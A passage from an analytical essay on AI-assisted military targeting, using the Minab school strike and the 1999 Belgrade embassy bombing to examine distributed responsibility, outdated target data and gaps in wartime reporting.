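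Showing the age of information did harm in the RoboLeader experiment, so a date in the corner of Maven's screen might not help. A clearer message would be "nobody has confirmed since 2016 that this site is military", and the software could keep such a site off strike lists until somebody confirms it.

Extra checks also need people. Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If a basic check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is about 50 hours each for ten people but more than 12 working weeks for one. The officials were unsure whether a review would have identified the school, although a review can include mapping the civilians nearby.

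In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The missiles worked as semi-autonomous weapons are supposed to, and the interface clauses in the American directive probably do not cover separate software like Maven.

### Distributed agency

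Bode uses the term "distributed agency" when the capacity to decide and act comes from people and machines working together and no longer belongs wholly to either. The way they interact may leave more room for human decisions or for the machine's output. In a military headquarters, many people and programs contribute at once, and the person who approves an attack may judge only a small part of it.

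The next table shows how this could happen with an outdated target, using a simplified, hypothetical case based on the roles the Los Angeles Times lists.

| Contributor | Question they answer | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, ten years earlier | What is this site? | The images available then |
| Ranking program | Which sites matter most to the plan? | The site's label |
| Targeting officer | Which weapon should hit it, and where? | The label and the rank |
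| Lawyer | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | The label and the estimate of civilians nearby |
| Commander | Does the strike serve the operation? | Everything above |
| Launch crew | Do the coordinates match the order? | The order |

Everyone involved could do their job correctly and still destroy a school, because nobody has to check whether the site's label is still accurate. If the commander has to approve 80 such targets in an hour, she has 45 seconds for each. She exercises real judgement about the operation, but very little about whether this building is a lawful target.

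Her approval may still make her the person everyone blames, which Bode, borrowing a phrase, calls a "moral crumple zone". This resembles the nominal control that Boardman and McNeish describe, but here a whole headquarters can produce it without anyone intending to comply with a policy only on paper.

*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska argued that the machine's influence becomes impossible to separate from the human's. Neil Davison of the ICRC added that software can only supply a technical proxy for a legal judgement. It can detect a tank's shape, for example, but whether soldiers may lawfully attack that tank at that moment depends on the circumstances. In a long decision chain, the risk is that each person treats the proxy as a legal judgement someone else has already made.

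One could reply that targeting has always been divided among many people. No commander in a large air campaign has personally studied every photograph. Commanders rely on specialists because they are better at their parts of the work, and because several people can catch a mistake that one would miss. Bode also calls targeting a networked process with many stages, and traces the use of automation in weapons back to at least the 1960s.

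The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports the reply. American aircraft struck the embassy, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, and the databases used to check targets did not show its new location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, although no AI was involved.

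But software can make the old problem worse. When staff took hours to compile a list, someone had time to wonder about a building and phone the analyst. A process that takes minutes removes that opportunity unless someone deliberately restores it. A good staff officer can also volunteer that she is unsure, whereas Bode lists an inability to say "I don't know" as a typical trait of machines. That may change, as Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the same panel, said developers were trying to make systems flag when they may be less reliable.

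Dividing the work is therefore not a fault in itself, as long as someone is responsible for each essential question. A requirement could assign each question to a named post and have the system show the approving commander who last confirmed the site's use, when, and whether that was a person or a program. An army could test this by slipping five outdated sites into a planning exercise and recording how many reach the final list. The exercise should run at wartime speed because, as Klonowska points out, a user with one hour will work with such a system very differently from a user with five hours.

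### What wartime records leave out

Governments at war publish what helps them. Ukraine's figures come from a ministry that wants support from allies and uses its own system to verify the videos behind those figures. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders make every decision and Israel's account of its directives also help each government defend its war as lawful. These statements may be true, but outsiders cannot check them against records.

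The number of known mistakes is a poor guide to the total. The Minab strike became widely known because it killed more than 150 people at a school. A missile that mistakenly hit an empty warehouse or a car on a remote road might have gone unnoticed, so one known disaster among 1,000 targets does not mean the error rate was 0.1%.

The three armies are also not known to have published how many proposed targets they rejected, or how many of the proposals were wrong. Without rejection counts, a headquarters that reviewed 1,250 proposals and rejected 250 would look the same from outside as one that reviewed 1,005 and rejected five, because both would have struck 1,000 targets. Like the acceptance rates in the experiments, rejection counts would mean little without the number of wrong proposals.

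The Minab report might supply some of them for a single strike. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By mid-October it had apparently not appeared. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete.
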